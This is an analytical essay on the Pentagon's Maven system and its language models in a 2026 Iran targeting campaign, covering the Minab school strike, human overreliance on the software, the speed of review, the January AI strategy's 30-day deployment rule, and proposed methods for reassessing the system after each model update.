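Officials have confirmed that Maven's users relied heavily on generative AI during the campaign, but they haven't said which targets it influenced. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said daily use reached about 20 billion tokens (word fragments) at one point. The spokesperson said Maven can search intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action, but the Pentagon gave no specific examples from Iran.

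Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that Maven had more than 50,000 users. At peak token use, that would average about 400,000 tokens per user per day, so people could have read only a small part of what the models processed. Stanley's testimony, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), credits Maven but doesn't name a language model.

News organisations identified the model as Anthropic's Claude but disagree about its role. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* reports that two unnamed sources told The Washington Post the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude doesn't recommend targets directly and is closer to a sophisticated interface for Maven's other software. Both accounts could be true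 if Claude presented rankings that other software had produced. An assessor would need to know which software produced the rankings, because wrong rankings and misleading summaries require different tests.

Some later claims go beyond this evidence. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. The Post's sources spoke of hundreds of suggestions, and 1,000 was the number of targets struck. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that defence officials said in a legal filing that xAI's chatbot helped to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The filing opposed a lawsuit against xAI's data facilities, so officials had a reason to stress the chatbot's importance. Their claim also fits poorly with CSIS's finding that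 Anthropic had supplied Maven's language models up to then.

### Pace and human review

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days, an average of roughly 340 a day. Stanley told Congress that the technology had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that it had cut the time to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. He didn't define either interval, and neither figure gives the time a person spent checking a target.

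In Defense One's account of the human stages, intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a no-strike list, a weapons specialist matches munitions to targets, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into orders. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said humans kept the final decision on what to strike and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. There seem to be no public figures for how long reviewers took or how many proposed targets they rejected.

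The stages may also be less independent than they look. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude drafted legal justifications for strikes. A lawyer who starts from one of these drafts could repeat its mistakes.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. If 20 people each worked 12 hours to check 1,000 targets, they would have about 14 minutes per target. The actual number of reviewers in 2026 isn't public, and planners chose many first-day targets in advance, so reviewers may have had longer. But a unit that cuts its staff this far could lose people who noticed mistakes as well as people who copied data between systems.

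### The school at Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

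The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show walls and separate entrances by 2017. One US analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff fed the site into Maven with its old military classification, and it emerged as a recommended first-day target. The officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this.

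| Claim | Who supports or disputes it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Officials in the inquiry and UN investigators; the US government hasn't publicly accepted responsibility | Strongly supported |
| The database still listed the site as military | Unnamed officials, in several news reports | Consistently reported |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials in the inquiry | Reported, but the inquiry's findings are unpublished |
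| Maven's software was at fault | Palantir says there is no evidence of this and that it isn't responsible for the underlying data | Not established |
| A language model chose the school | Members of Congress asked whether AI had identified it; the Bloomberg account doesn't name a language model | No public evidence |

In March, officials had told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error and not new technology (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The later account is compatible with this, since the outdated record would be the root cause and overreliance on Maven would help explain why nobody caught it.

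The staff apparently believed that the software made a check it didn't make, which is a different kind of overreliance from accepting a wrong label. A trial with planted wrong labels could miss that belief, so testers would also have to plant an outdated database record and ask users what they thought Maven had verified. An analyst who drew the control structure for STPA might have found the other weakness, which was that no channel carried the 2019 observation to the people choosing targets.

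Some of the reported causes had little to do with AI. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. The Bloomberg account does not establish whether a review would have saved the school.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon says its investigation is continuing. In October, sources said that officials planned to hold back the Pentagon's report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Outsiders cannot check how much weight the Pentagon's investigators gave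 to overreliance until the report is released.

### The January strategy and the remaining legal duties

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy on 9 January. His memo requires the AI office to arrange vendor deliveries so that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying models. It also creates the board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The Department of War also told its leaders to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning that a model may not do quite what its users intend.

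A programme could receive a new model within 30 days and test it before using it for targeting, since the memo doesn't order every unit to adopt every new model. But the memo calls for monthly reports on deployment speed, and its other measures are usage and mission impact. A manager who delays a model to test it with operators would score poorly on speed, and none of the measures includes the wrong recommendations that operators accept.

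The board can't waive a law, and the clearest recent provision on AI models is section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. It directs a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing them, which is a weaker requirement than testing each model before use. IAPS calls for more testing until the framework is complete. Federal law has long required operational testing before major weapons programmes enter full production, but adding a new model to existing software may not trigger that rule.

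Most methods for assessing human-AI teams rest on standards, manuals and guidance, which a programme can ignore or ask the board to waive. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is no substitute because, as IAPS points out, it doesn't cover software that recommends targets to people. In each attack, the law of war still requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, whatever software recommended it.

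### Applying the catalogue to Maven

The public record supports some entries in a catalogue of teaming failures much better than others.

| Failure mode | What is documented or reported | What is only plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Officials in the Minab inquiry reported it for Maven as a whole | Users accepted a language model's recommendation because it was fluent |
| Pace overwhelms review | The pace is documented; officials reported that compressed planning contributed to the strike | More review time would have saved the school |
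| Unclear uncertainty | The targeting record was outdated | Maven's screen gave users no sign of its age |
| Behaviour shifts after an update | Officials plan to change models often | An update to Maven's model has already misled users |

Kane and Chaudhry warn that precise coordinates and well-written priorities could make operators defer too much to the model. They cite a benchmark on which models gave false answers to 27–85% of short factual questions. Those rates probably don't apply to Maven, because the benchmark dates from 2025 and tests models' recall of training data, while Maven's model can draw on intelligence reports. It could still misinterpret a report or leave out a doubt the analyst expressed.

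Training might help users notice such errors, but it has lagged behind access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal. Stanley reported that the portal had 1.2 million users and that more than 30,000 people had been trained, equal to about 2.5% of the number of users.

The Naval Postgraduate School's list also includes a root cause in which events move too fast for people and machines to decide. The pace at Minab was different, because a school is a fixed site and the attackers had set the deadline themselves. They could in principle have postponed any target that nobody had recently checked.

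### Why a changing model strains a catalogue

The Navy's grid of root causes and weapon functions works because a weapon has a short, stable list of functions, which a language model lacks. Maven's users can build their own assistants, and by September the Pentagon was extending the system to logistics, readiness and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). A grid drawn up in March to assess target summaries would have had no row for munitions forecasts.

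A model update may also make the likelihoods in the catalogue outdated, even though the failure types still apply, since people can over-trust any model. Suppose an old model gets 6% of its target summaries wrong, usually by garbling a date, and analysts have learned to check dates. They accept 30% of the wrong summaries, so 1.8% of all summaries are wrong and accepted. A new model gets only 3% wrong, but its errors are subtler and analysts accept 80% of them, which raises the figure to 2.4%. The team therefore does worse with the new model, even though it makes half as many errors, at least until analysts learn to spot them. They may not have time to learn if another model arrives a month later.

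Maven's users face a switch from Claude to another company's model, which could be a larger change than a new version of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

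Palantir also updated the surrounding software after the Minab strike, adding a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The function could prevent a similar strike, but it could also encourage the belief that contributed to this one, because users who know that Maven checks for outdated intelligence may stop checking themselves. Nobody has published the share of outdated records that the function misses.

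### What reassessment after each update would require

A full assessment every month would be impractical, but a programme could concentrate on what has changed:

1. **Replay old cases.** Testers give both models the same stored cases, task by task, and look first at those that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Operators have had no practice at catching these errors.
2. **Repeat the operator trial for dangerous tasks.** Testers plant the new model's own mistakes, because an acceptance rate from the old model won't do.
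3. **Release in stages.** The new model starts with work such as supply summaries, while the old one continues to support targeting until the trial is over.
4. **Record the version.** Each recommendation carries the model's version, so investigators can trace an error and the unit can return to the earlier model.

The first step needs about 300 error-free cases per task to show, by the rule of three, that the rate of serious errors is below 1%. Twenty tasks would need 6,000 cases. The model could answer them overnight, but a person grading each answer in five minutes would need 500 hours. For the second step, a half-day trial with 60 operators on each of five dangerous tasks would use 150 working days, equivalent to taking about seven people off other duties for a month.

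An organisation that has asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in one year can afford this. Finding the time may be harder, because the 30 days start at public release, and security approval and installation on classified networks use up part of them before any operator can try the model.

### The dispute over speed

Officials argue that the old methods were dangerous too. Analysts once watched drone video for 16 hours a day, and in some cases nobody reviewed the footage at all. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software collected the data, they could have more time to check a target. Stanley told an industry conference that people and machines both make mistakes alone, and that having them check each other could save lives. In September he called the Pentagon's traditional way of working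 "the most risky course of action". Cooper argued for speed so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react.

Critics doubt that the human check works as Stanley describes. Mikey Dickerson, who founded the US Digital Service, argues in Military Times that giving a person no job except approving a machine's actions is a design failure. His example is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that stopped so often for trivial errors that its operators restarted it out of habit. It gave six patients overdoses, three of them fatal. Kane and Chaudhry are less hostile to speed and consider the removal of many barriers overdue. They worry that a model with unmapped failures will lose operators' trust and that units will then bypass it. Hasty fielding could therefore cause disuse as well as overreliance, and the Pentagon would lose the advantage it sought by moving quickly.

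The officials' evidence mostly compares Maven with the eight or nine disconnected systems it replaced. That comparison is a good argument for having Maven, but it is weak evidence on whether a unit should change Maven's language model within a month. A unit that waits six weeks for a trial can usually keep using the old model, so it misses only the new model's advantage over the old one during that time. If the unit has to give up the old model, as with Claude, waiting might leave it without a language model, and officials would have a stronger case for hurrying.

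### Pfaff's argument about fit

Even good reliability tests may not show whether a commander should act on a model's plan. Pfaff, of the US Army War College, distinguishes puzzles, which have a right answer, from mysteries, which don't. Whether a vehicle is a tank is a puzzle, so testers can count a model's mistakes. What an enemy commander intends is a mystery. A plan can fail even if it was the best available, or succeed despite bad reasoning, so its outcome is a poor guide to the quality of the advice.

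Pfaff would therefore assess the people, software, data and procedures as one system. He asks whether the system presents the relevant facts clearly (representational fit), produces plausible explanations (inferential fit), and corrects itself after feedback (adaptive fit). He also draws on the argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. The example of the more accurate summaries shows how this could happen.

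Minab supports part of Pfaff's case. Reportedly, the information that would have saved the school existed, but the wider system did not present it to the planners or correct the record in the seven years after an analyst noticed the change. A more reliable language model might have made no difference. But whether the building was a school was a puzzle in Pfaff's sense, and ordinary checks of the data's age and accuracy could have answered it.

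His proposal is harder to use before fielding because he gives no threshold for adequate fit, and commanders would judge fit over repeated decisions in operations. A release authority could at least turn his three questions into exercises, for example by changing a site's status partway through and timing how long the correction takes to reach the person approving the strike. The standard would also have to be stricter than in his comparison with predators, which need to catch only enough prey to survive, because a targeting team can succeed often enough to win a campaign and still kill people who had no part in it.
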